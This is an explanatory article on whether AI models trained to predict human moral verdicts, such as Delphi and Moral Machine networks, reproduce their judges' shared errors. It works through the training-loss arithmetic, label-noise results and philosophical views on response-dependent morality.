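# Whether AI trained to predict human moral judgments learns human error or moral truth

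## Moral verdicts as training data

A moral verdict is a judgment on a case, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", given without reasons. Since about 2020, artificial intelligence researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these verdicts and trained language models to reproduce them. They do this partly because software that screens job applications or steers cars already acts in situations that raise moral questions, and general principles have proved hard to turn into instructions that a computer can apply case by case. Verdicts are convenient training data because people judge everyday cases quickly and for modest pay.

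A model trained to predict human moral judgments scores well when its answers match people's answers. A high score could mean that the model has learned something about right and wrong, or that it has learned what a particular group of people tend to call right and wrong, including the cases in which those people are mistaken.

### From a case to a label

Researchers start with a case, usually a sentence or two about something a person does. They show it to a judge, the person whose verdict will become the case's label in the training data. The judge may be an expert but is more often a crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online.

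The model then assigns a probability to each possible label for the case. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the judge's label more probable, usually by minimizing −log p(label | case) summed over all the cases. For each case, this penalty is close to zero when the model gives the judge's label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The recorded label is the only standard of correctness in the formula. Researchers also keep some labelled cases out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these cases on which the model's prediction matches the label.

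A verdict predictor is a model trained to output the verdict that human judges would give. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, a paper by researchers at Duke University and the University of Guelph, sketches how one might build such a model from scratch. Perhaps 1,000 people would each describe perhaps 100 moral problems in their own words, then judge 100 problems written by other participants. The researchers would train the model on 90% of the cases, test it on the remaining 10%, revise it, and test it again on a fresh set. The resulting system need not endorse or understand the verdicts it predicts. The paper argues that it can forecast which acts people will call wrong but cannot explain why people call them wrong, much less why the acts are wrong.

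### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi is probably the best-known system for predicting moral verdicts. A team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021, and its public demo received more than four million queries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describe its purpose as predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States about everyday situations. They say that they did not design it to prescribe a "moral truth", and they released its training data without endorsing the judgments in it. They also defend learning from the public's verdicts, arguing that it leaves less room for researchers' own values.

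The training data is a collection of 1.7 million judgments called the Commonsense Norm Bank. The team assembled it from existing datasets, chiefly Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, Social Bias Frames and ETHICS. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a longer account of the same system, break the collection down by source:

| Source dataset | Items in the Norm Bank | What the crowdworkers did |
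|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | about 1,449,000 | Read everyday situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories, and wrote rules of thumb about them |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Took a given norm and wrote one action that follows it and one that breaks it |
| Social Bias Frames | about 28,000 | Marked whether online posts were offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS (commonsense section) | about 21,000 | Wrote and labelled short scenarios, from which the designers kept only uncontroversial ones |

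Another 28,000 items, from a dataset called Scruples, are questions about which of two situations is more acceptable. They play little part in the published results.

The figure of 1.7 million counts items, not separate human judgments. A rule of thumb in Social Chemistry joins a judgment ("it's okay") to an action ("to turn down trips you don't want to attend"). The team made several items from one such rule by presenting the action alone, as a question, or with the surrounding situation attached. The team also had software reverse the judgment, so that "it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became an item whose correct answer is "no, it's ok". Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, which only 137 crowdworkers took part in making. These rules yielded the 1.45 million items in the table, roughly 87% of the Norm Bank.

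Those 137 people were not representative of humanity, or of the United States. About 89% identified as white, 80% had a bachelor's degree, an associate's degree or some college education, and 94% had lived in the country for at least ten years. The judges behind Moral Stories and Social Bias Frames had similar demographics. The team found no published demographics for ETHICS.

The team built Delphi from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They used a version with extra training on commonsense questions, reasoning that judging conduct requires knowing, for instance, that electric sockets are dangerous. They then trained it on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. Given a situation, Delphi classifies it as good, bad, or neutral (up to the individual) and adds a short phrase. Given a statement such as "women cannot be scientists",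 it outputs agreement or disagreement.

Many of Delphi's outputs are sensible, and they shift with context. It calls "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. It judges killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It says throwing a ball is okay but throwing a meatball is rude. To check that these were more than a few lucky cases, the team wrote 259 situations by adding or changing details in simple ones. Delphi's accuracy on these was 88.7%, while GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, reached 72.6% with thirty worked examples in its prompt. So Delphi had learned patterns that carry over to new cases.

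### What 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out items from the Norm Bank. General language models given no examples scored between 60.2% (GPT-3) and 79.5% (GPT-4). The comparison stops at GPT-4, a 2023 model, so it doesn't show how the far more capable systems of late 2026 would do.

Even as a historical result, the gap between Delphi's 92.8% and GPT-3's 60.2% needs interpreting, partly because the two figures do not come from quite the same test. Delphi's figure equals the average of two human ratings in the team's longer account, 91.2% for free-form answers and 94.3% for yes/no answers. For these ratings, the team asked three crowdworkers whether each answer in a random sample was plausible and took the majority view. GPT-3's figure equals the average of two automatic scores. On automatic scoring of the free-form items,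 with "good" and "neutral" counted as one class, GPT-3 got 52.3% right, while a program that always gave the most common label would have got 66.1%. Thirty worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score to 68.9%, which suggests that some of its deficit was unfamiliarity with the labelling conventions. Delphi, which had trained on more than a million items that followed those conventions, scored 93.5%, or 80.4% when the test kept "good", "neutral" and "bad" apart.

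The number of training items mattered less than one might expect. A model trained on 0.1% of them, about 1,400 items, reached 86.9% agreement with the human judgments. Training on the full set, over a million more items, raised agreement with the same kind of judge to 93.2%.

These scores measure only agreement with the labels. The labels came mostly from educated, white American crowdworkers, whose judgments served as the standard of correctness. A verdict predictor can score 92.8% against these labels whether or not they are sound.

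Delphi also gave answers that hardly any crowdworker would give. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and "performing genocide" as wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as okay. These are failures of prediction, and a model that matched people more closely would avoid them. The team's audits also found social biases, some of which may have come from the data itself, and closer matching would not correct those.

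### When a verdict is mistaken

Calling a label faulty does not require taking a side on whether moral facts exist. A moral verdict is an error if it fails some standard other than itself, and there are at least two candidates for that standard. If there are moral facts, a verdict can be wrong about them. Someone who doubts that there are any can still judge a verdict by whether the person who gave it would accept it when informed, attentive and unbiased.

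*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* argues for this more modest standard. Most people, including many who reject objective moral truth, agree that a moral judgment should not rest on ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias, and they criticize one another on these grounds. Calling these influences distortions therefore applies a standard that the people making the judgments already hold.

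The paper gives the example of a kidney surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney from a donor killed in a car crash. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. If he would reject his choice the next day, when he was rested and had read the charts, then it was a moral error by his own standards, whatever the truth about moral facts. The vast majority of people in the researchers' preliminary surveys said that wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Anyone who says this but makes choices that favour the rich is also making an error by their own standards.

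The two standards can give different verdicts. The paper allows that even a fully informed, rational and impartial observer might sometimes be wrong about what is right. A person who believes in moral facts may therefore count some labels as wrong even if no improvement in the judges' information or attention would change them.

The effect of errors on a training set depends on whether the judges make the same ones. Random errors differ from judge to judge and cancel when many verdicts are combined. If a hundred people are asked whether a neighbour was rude to mow the lawn at nine in the evening, one may have slept badly and find everything rude that day, while another may misread the time as nine in the morning and see no problem. Their errors push in opposite directions, so the overall balance of verdicts barely changes. Jiang and colleagues compare this to guessing the number of marbles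 in a jar, where single guesses may be far off but the average of many comes closer to the true number.

Shared error is a mistake that most judges make in the same direction. Smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world. If researchers had asked people then whether it was wrong to light a cigarette in a crowded office, most would probably have answered "acceptable", many of them without knowing what the smoke did to their colleagues. That verdict was an error by the standard of what they would have accepted if informed. Asking ten thousand more people of the same period would mostly have added labels with the same error. In the marble example, this is as if the glass magnified the marbles, so that everyone guessed too high and the average was too high as well.

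A majority vote filters out occasional mistakes but makes common ones more likely to end up in the label. Suppose three judges reach their verdicts independently. If each has a 20% chance of being mistaken about a case, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If a misconception is so common that each has an 80% chance of being mistaken, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time. The label is then less reliable than a single judge's verdict, and adding more judges would make it worse.

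People disagree about how much errors in human moral verdicts matter when the verdicts are used as training data. On one view, a model trained to predict verdicts learns human moral psychology, including shared errors, because training rewards it for matching them. Others think human judgment is the right target, either because there is no standard beyond it or because nobody has the authority to impose a different one. A third group accepts that the verdicts contain errors and would correct them by using better questions or better judges, an approach with roots in a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. Some researchers expect a capable model to learn the pattern behind people's verdicts without all of their mistakes. Others would train models on moral arguments and principles because they think reasons apply to more cases than verdicts alone.

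## The argument that a verdict predictor learns its judges' errors

The argument that a verdict predictor learns its judges' errors has four steps.

1. Training pushes the predictor towards the answer with the lowest penalty on each case, and the penalty depends only on the judges' verdicts.
2. The answer with the lowest penalty is a summary of those verdicts, such as their average or the verdict that most judges gave.
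3. On some cases most judges make the same mistake, and there the summary is mistaken too.
4. So a predictor that fits the verdicts as well as possible repeats the mistake, and more verdicts from the same kind of judge do not help.

We can prove with algebra that the best-fitting answer summarizes the verdicts. The argument also depends on a claim about people, which is that most judges sometimes make the same mistake. Much of the disagreement is about how often they do so and who gets to call it a mistake.

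### The answer with the lowest penalty

Suppose ten judges rate an act on a scale from 0 (acceptable) to 4 (very wrong). Five give it 0, two give it 1 and three give it 4, so the average rating is 1.4.

One common training objective is squared error, (rating − prediction)². For a prediction c, the average penalty over the ten judges is

(1.4 − c)² + 3.04.

The 3.04 is the variance of the ratings, which measures how much the judges disagree and does not depend on the prediction. The other part is zero at c = 1.4, so the average rating has the lowest penalty, although no judge gave it. Predicting 0, the rating that half of the judges chose, has a penalty of 5.0.

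Cross-entropy is the −log p penalty on which most language models train. Here the model assigns a probability q to each rating, and its average penalty is

−[0.5 log q(0) + 0.2 log q(1) + 0.3 log q(4)].

This sum equals a fixed amount, which depends only on how much the judges disagree, plus a gap that is zero when the model's probabilities match the judges' proportions and positive otherwise. So the model does best by outputting the full distribution of verdicts, 50%, 20% and 30%. As Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of Delphi, even a model that predicts new cases well can therefore at best approximate a poll of the population that supplied the labels, at the time it supplied them.

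*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the whole spread of labels because disagreement between judges often reflects real differences in how they see a case. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also treats the distribution of labels as what a model should learn.

Right-or-wrong scoring gives a prediction a penalty of 1 for each judge it mismatches and 0 for each judge it matches. In the example, predicting 0 misses five judges out of ten, predicting 4 misses seven and predicting 1 misses eight, so the most common verdict has the lowest penalty. Accuracy on a benchmark, a standard test with fixed answers, works this way. Training with cross-entropy gives the same result if developers first replace the verdicts on each case with the most common one, because the best prediction then gives that verdict a probability of 1.

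*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) used majority labels for 148 short cases about breaking rules. In one case, a summer camp bans cannonball jumps into the pool so that the splashing won't ruin some artwork, and a small girl who makes little noise but a big splash wants to jump. About 32% of the 60 people who judged the case thought she could, but the label records only the majority's view that she may not.

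### Shared error and random error in a label

A rating can be written as a sum:

rating = t + b + e.

Here t is the rating that the act deserves by whatever standard of correctness one accepts, b is the shared error on this case, and e is the random error, which averages zero. With this sum in the squared-error formula, the average penalty for a prediction c is

(t + b − c)² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the random errors. The lowest penalty is at c = t + b, the deserved rating plus the shared error. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, derive the same formula without the b. They use it to argue that in a large dataset the widest gaps between a model and the data often reflect random noise, so they are a poor guide to improving the model. The σ² is the same for every prediction, so random error does not change which prediction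 is best. Shared error does, because it sits inside the bracket together with the truth, and the ratings contain only the sum of the two.

Averaging more ratings reduces random error but not the error that judges share. Suppose an act deserves a 3, the judges share an error of −1, and their independent random errors have a variance of 1. The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n, where the 1 comes from the shared error. This is 2 for one judge, 1.01 for a hundred, and 1.0001 for ten thousand.

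Something similar holds for labels such as "wrong" and "acceptable", which can't be added up like numbers. If incorrect labels are in the minority on every case, the majority label is always correct and a learner can recover it. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a general version of this, in which the error rate can vary widely between cases. Any method that converges on the best classifier for the noisy labels then also converges on the best one for the correct labels. The result fails once the incorrect label is the more common one for a case.

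### A thousand cases

Omission bias is a preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 10 deaths per million children but cause 5. Someone who thinks giving the vaccine is wrong because they would be causing those 5 deaths shows omission bias.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases. On 850 of them, each judge has a 90% chance of giving the correct verdict. The other 150 are omission cases like the vaccine case, and on these each judge has only a 30% chance. A single judge is right on average on 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81% of the cases. With many judges per case, the majority is right on practically all of the 850 and wrong on practically all of the 150. A perfect predictor of the majority is therefore right on about 85%.

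Now let someone who always gives the correct verdict take a benchmark whose answers are the majority's verdicts.

| | Correct verdicts | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 81% | 87% |
| A perfect majority predictor | 85% | 100% |
| A flawless moral judge | 100% | 85% |

The flawless judge comes last, two points behind an ordinary person, because the benchmark counts each of the 150 correct omission verdicts as a mistake. If each label came from one judge instead of a majority, the predictor would score 87% and the flawless judge 81%. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that any benchmark presupposes a ground truth to score against, and that even experts dispute whether ethics has one. The table uses the majority's verdicts as the ground truth.

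The judges' accuracy on ordinary cases has almost no effect on the predictor's 85%. If they were right on 99% of the 850 ordinary cases, a single judge would be right on about 89% of all cases, and the majority predictor, still at 85%, would be less accurate than the judges it learned from. If they were right on only 60% of the 850, a single judge would be right on 55.5% of all cases, but with enough judges per case the predictor would again reach 85%. The cap depends on how many cases most judges get wrong. Raising their accuracy on the omission cases from 30% to 45% would not change the cap, but raising it above 50% would remove the cap, given enough judges per case.

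Even pooling more judges helps only up to a point. With one judge per label, 81% of the labels are correct. This rises to 85.9% with three judges and 86.7% with five. It then falls, because extra judges add more errors on the omission cases than they remove on the others, and at a hundred judges it is down to 85.0%.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose that on a share ε of cases the noisy labels carry little or no signal about the correct one, as happens when the most common label is wrong. With two possible labels, no method that sees only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error (mistakes beyond those of the best possible classifier) below ε/2, however much data it has. In the example ε is 0.15, so the best possible guarantee is 7.5 percentage points. The factor of a half arises because a learner that knew which cases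 were suspect, but not whether the majority was wrong on them, could guess at random and be right on half. Without that knowledge, fitting the labels as they stand guarantees an excess error of at most about ε, given enough data. That is near the best available guarantee, though it leaves the errors in place. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly find that learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

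The figures in the example are invented. If most judges erred on 5 cases in 1,000 instead of 150, a flawless judge would lose half a percentage point on the benchmark, and few people would worry. The example also assumes that the omission verdicts are errors. Many philosophers hold that doing harm really is worse than allowing it. On their view, the majority may be right about the vaccine, and the predictor that repeats its verdict has learned something true. The arithmetic is the same on either view, so it cannot be used to show which is correct.

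### The easy goal inference problem

Repairing the labels would require working out which verdicts are mistakes. A problem posed by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shows how hard this is. He imagines a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and a computer with unlimited power to study it. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the usual obstacles of too little data and too little computing power, but he still considers it wide open.

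If a table perfectly predicts what a person will do, a system that copies it will act only as well as that person. To do better, the system needs a model of human error to identify which entries to discard. In narrow tasks, a crude model is enough, such as one that assumes a driver usually picks the better route and sometimes errs at random. Christiano doubts that anything so simple works for designing a city or setting policy, where people depart from their goals in complicated ways. He suspects that describing those departures would be no easier than describing human behaviour in full.

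The same is true of a table of moral verdicts. Suppose a judge calls it wrong to give the vaccine. Perhaps she thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and has applied her view correctly. Or perhaps she cares equally about all the children, and the thought of causing a death led her to misjudge the case. Both explanations fit the verdict, and one can extend either to fit every other verdict in the table.

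### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about this problem. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores actions by how far they serve what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and good sense. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer R from it.

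Their first result is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour. So observing behaviour, for however long, cannot by itself rule out any set of values. They compare this to Hume's point that a description of what is the case does not settle what ought to be without a further assumption.

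Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and three absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person wants whatever they do, so they never make a mistake. In the third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person has exactly reversed values and pursues them backwards. For example, a judge who condemns cruelty could be someone who approves of it and always misreports this.

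Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is longer than the absurd ones, because it must include a lot of detail about particular biases. In one study, seeing an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to explain why, and by how much. They give reasons for the conjecture but don't prove it. Their results about the absurd accounts assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition.

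People regularly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They write that their result is "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. But someone still has to choose them, even if we ask people about their own errors, because the answers are more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that these answers vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

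The theorem covers an observer who only watches. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask what changes when the observer can intervene. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed with unknown probabilities and learns from the outcomes, while the observer sees only the choices. To a user who overlooks a fifth of all successes, an option that works 50% of the time will seem to work 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that, over any length of time, this user's pattern of choices is identical to that of an accurate user whose option does work 40% of the time, so the observer can do no better than chance at telling the two users apart.

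They get a better result for confirmation bias, which here means discounting failures of an option one already trusts. If an observer makes the trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up and a biased user will stick with it. This test doesn't identify the user who overlooks a fifth of successes, because that user notices failures normally. Whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias is an open question.

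Applied to moral verdicts, this suggests that researchers learn more about error by changing what a judge sees than by collecting more verdicts of the same kind. They might describe one case in two equivalent ways. If the judge's verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts was a mistake, though researchers can't tell which from the change alone. Modeling error explicitly can also help in practice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training models from human feedback, describes earlier work in which modeling known kinds of irrationality gave better estimates of what people want than assuming they behave rationally, though researchers had to know the kind of irrationality first.

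### Averages and wrong answers

Talat and colleagues object to averaging moral verdicts at all. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. An ox has one weight, which anyone can check on a scale, and they call it a category error to treat moral questions the same way. They argue that the average verdict mostly reflects the status quo. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is widespread in Europe and the majority view in some areas. A model trained on crowdsourced verdicts could pick it up. They also mention past justifications of slavery and quote John Stuart Mill, who observed that a belief that was hard for anyone in one age to escape may look absurd to the next.

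Their objection combines two claims. The first, that the average verdict can be badly wrong, is step 3 of the argument with a vivid example added. The second, that morality has no single checkable answer, makes it harder to call any verdict wrong. Talat and colleagues still call discrimination against Roma people unethical, so they must be relying on some standard other than majority opinion. The modest standard, what people would accept if they were informed, attentive and unbiased, is probably enough here, since hostility to a whole people tends to rest on ignorance and bias. But if some people would keep the prejudice even under those conditions, we could call them mistaken only by making a stronger claim about moral truth.

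They also make a complaint that could be made even if the predictor's every verdict were correct. Societies revise their morals through argument, and a model that turns existing verdicts into new ones gives people no way to argue back. They call this "populism without democracy".

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would not thereby be good at mathematics, because it would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Suppose most people in a survey say that 8 divided by ½ is 4. The best predictor of the survey would answer 4, while a system that could do the sum would answer 16 and be marked wrong. Kilov and colleagues conclude that researchers who score models on how well they match people's verdicts have confused predicting moral judgments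 with moral reasoning.

The comparison is persuasive partly because everyone can check that the answer is 16. For many moral questions, there is no agreed way to check the answer. The comparison therefore shows that prediction and competence are different, but not how often a system has one without the other in ethics.

### Verdict predictors as theories of moral psychology

Some researchers build verdict predictors to study people, and they count a faithfully copied bias as a success. Much of this work uses the Moral Machine, an online game in which players chose whether a self-driving car should stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The game collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) allows that someone who doubts there are moral facts could fairly use such data to measure what a society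 accepts, but it criticizes researchers for presenting these sociological facts as facts about ethics.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, avoid that confusion by making human judgment their subject. They trained a neural network on about 12.5 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians, using cross-entropy and holding out a fifth of the data. The network predicted 77.4% of the held-out decisions. They then compared it with simple models that a person can interpret. A model that gave every character equal weight, pets included, predicted 57.1%. One that gave each of the 20 kinds of character its own value reached 73.2%, and adding penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally raised this to 76.3%. The penalty for swerving represents a preference for allowing harm over doing it. The most accurate of the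 simple models therefore includes the same preference that is treated as an error in the 1,000-case example.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal and colleagues used a network trained on about 15.2 million decisions as a stand-in for human moral judgment. The network approximates what they call the "true function", the pattern of people's judgments with random noise removed. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 players chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% made that kind of choice. The network predicted 16.8% for the first dilemma, in line with the similar ones and far from the actual result.

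Shared attitudes do fit with the surrounding data, so the network kept them. When the researchers gave their readable model a rule that humans come before animals, its predictions improved overall but went wrong when the humans were criminals. Players were less willing to sacrifice a pet to save a criminal from the car, and the network had learned this. In a follow-up experiment, new participants chose between saving a dog and saving one of four people. The rate at which they saved the criminal was 11% to 28% lower than the rates for a homeless man, an old man and an ordinary adult man.

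Another pattern looks even more like an error by the participants' own standards. Players counted illegal crossing against pedestrians. When there was no crossing signal, so nobody could tell whether a person was crossing legally, players treated an athlete in the car's path as about half at fault, but a fat person almost as if they had broken the law. Agrawal and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning, in which people resolve an unclear fact in favor of the person they already prefer. Probably few players would defend this if someone pointed it out.

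A network that captures people's tendencies to put criminals closer to dogs and give athletes the benefit of the doubt is a good theory for a psychologist. If the same network is installed in a car, it will reproduce those tendencies in its decisions, and its accuracy score will be just as high. Jin and colleagues also treat language models as accounts of human moral judgment. They got better predictions by prompting a model to work through the steps that cognitive scientists think people follow when they decide whether a rule has an exception. Imitating human reasoning more closely made the model agree more with the majority, but a test with majority labels could not show whether its verdicts were also morally better.

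### Departures from the best fit

The argument applies to a model that fits its labels as well as possible, and no real model does. Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs was one failure to fit the labels. General-purpose language models also learn from much besides labelled verdicts, including books, arguments and further training by their developers, so the argument does not establish what they will output.

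*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such departure. Larger language models agree closely with the average preferences in the Moral Machine data but express them far more strongly, giving almost the same answer every time where people split. In the 1,000-case example, a predictor that departed from the best fit in this way would turn a 70/30 split on the vaccine into nearly 100/0, so the minority's correct answer would almost disappear and the majority's error would remain.

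The argument also leaves open whether a predictor contains information about the correct answer, because step 4 concerns only the errors it outputs. To predict that people will say 4 when asked to divide 8 by ½, a model might first calculate 16 and then apply the common misconception.

A learner with a built-in preference for simple rules may be unable, or slow, to pick up its judges' exceptions, which can make its verdicts better or worse than theirs. Both happened with the readable models in the Moral Machine studies. One simple model put humans before animals without exception, so it protected criminals as fully as everyone else and avoided a prejudice that the more accurate network had learned. An earlier simple model, which only added up penalties, did worse than people in another kind of dilemma. Its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally were so large that it gave a pregnant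 woman crossing illegally only a 41% chance of being saved over a cat crossing legally. About 78% of players saved the woman, and the network predicted 80%. The network needed more than 100,000 decisions to overtake the simple models, so a developer with less data would have had good reason to choose one of them.

Departures of this kind can move a model towards the correct verdicts or away from them, depending on what it follows instead of the judges. A model that follows a simple rule will be more accurate than its judges where their exceptions to the rule are prejudices, and less accurate where the exceptions are sound.

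## The view that human moral judgment is the right target

Human judgment may still be the right target for a model trained to predict moral verdicts, even if the model learns whatever its judges think, including their mistakes. Delphi's developers defend learning from the public as a way to keep their own moral opinions out of the system. Some philosophers think that moral truth itself depends on human judgment, in which case there may be no separate truth for the model to miss. Another argument is political: a machine that acts for a public should follow that public's judgment even where a philosopher thinks the public is wrong.

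### Keeping researchers' values out

Developers can give a system moral views from the top down, by choosing general principles for it to apply, or from the bottom up, by having it learn from verdicts on many cases. Jiang and colleagues worked from the bottom up partly because they think AI systems apply abstract rules badly. When the truth may hurt a loved one, a rule against lying can conflict with a rule against hurting loved ones, and the rules don't settle which should give way. Early AI researchers tried to write the rules of intelligence as logic, but their programs failed on varied real-world input, and systems that learned from examples did much better.

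Their other reason is to limit researchers' influence on the system's values. Anyone who writes principles for a machine has to decide which ones to consider, and their own moral views will shape that decision. A large collection of ordinary people's verdicts on simple, familiar situations leaves fewer such decisions to researchers. Jiang and colleagues claim only to reduce this influence, and they allow that complete neutrality may be impossible. They also presented the Norm Bank as a record of what its participants judged. Publishing it doesn't commit them to those judgments, just as a pollster can report that most people support the death penalty without supporting it.

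This is a good reason to collect verdicts, but it doesn't make them correct. Collecting them replaces some of the researchers' opinions with those of crowdworkers, and the researchers' choices still shape the data. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker discuss an example in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019). The Moral Machine's designers left race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas, so a car trained on the answers would have no racial preferences to copy. Kim and colleagues call the omission an ethical choice and argue that the result is bad anthropology, because it hides a widespread bias, and also unsound ethics, because nobody has evaluated the preferences that remain.

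It is also hard to use a predictor without endorsing its verdicts. Jiang and colleagues had Delphi pick the most morally positive of the sentences that another model proposed for a story. A developer who does this relies on the verdicts as a guide and can no longer say that they merely record what some people think.

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a model that learns only from crowdworkers will tend to pick up their shared prejudices, and they propose to correct it with principles. To measure the problem, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error, so the standard of correctness for this test came from the declaration rather than from crowdworkers. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements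 overall, and with about 6% of those about groups such as the poor, the homeless and the rich.

They then tried two corrections. For a version called Delphi+, they selected about 78,000 questions that visitors had typed into the public demo, most of them about race, gender and other identities, and asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. Errors on the rights test fell to 0.7%. Crowdworkers still supplied the labels, but the researchers had decided which subjects needed more labels.

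The other version, Delphi-Hybrid, uses ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The system breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds the verdicts that the rules imply. It then searches for the overall verdict that best resolves the contradictions among these verdicts. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rates achieving a greater good as positive and mass genocide as negative. The rule against killing also counts against mass genocide, and the final verdict is negative.

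Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from the demo and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The lower Norm Bank accuracy does not necessarily mean that its judgments were worse, because verdicts better than the crowdworkers' also count as errors on that test.

In an article for the Carnegie Council, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan complained that the developers of the original Delphi had dismissed ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic". They thought the team had overlooked two decades of scholarship on why neither approach is enough alone. The team agrees in its 2025 paper that neither is enough alone.

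### Moral truth that depends on judgment

On a common view, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight. If such people agree that it is red, they can't be wrong about its colour, so a model trained on their colour labels learns the true colours of things. David Hume compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, and some later philosophers have defended "response-dependent" theories, on which the moral status of an act depends on how certain people would respond to it. If they are right, moral questions differ from arithmetic, where 8 ÷ ½ is 16 whatever people say.

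The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives the general form of these theories, which for wrongness comes to this:

x is wrong if and only if S would respond to x with R in circumstances C.

A theory has to specify whose response counts (S), which response (R) and in what circumstances (C). Most ways of specifying these are absurd, such as the encyclopedia's example of a theory on which an act is wrong if J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at it first thing in the morning.

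The Norm Bank's labels would be correct by definition only if "wrong" meant whatever the American crowdworkers who supplied them would call wrong during a short paid task online. A majority of those crowdworkers could then never be mistaken. By the same reasoning, lighting a cigarette in a crowded office was acceptable when most people thought so and became wrong only when opinion changed, although the smoke had been harming people all along.

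Response-dependent theories therefore usually specify better circumstances than these. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then asks who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium, proposes a related theory of rightness. Crispin Wright's account is closer to verdict prediction because it uses judgments instead of attitudes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he holds that the judgments of a suitable subject determine the facts about a response-dependent quality.

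People also need suitable conditions to judge colour correctly. If everyone looks at a white wall under a red lamp and calls it pink, they are all mistaken. A crowdworker's quick verdict may likewise differ from the one they would give in ideal conditions. On a response-dependent theory, t in the earlier sum (rating = t + b + e) is the rating that suitable people would give in ideal conditions. The shared error b is the gap between that rating and the typical one, and the best-fitting prediction still includes it.

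A defender can't close this gap by defining ideal conditions as whatever conditions lead people to the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a shape is likewise circular if and only if perfect judges of circularity would call it circular, but this doesn't make circularity depend on our judgments.

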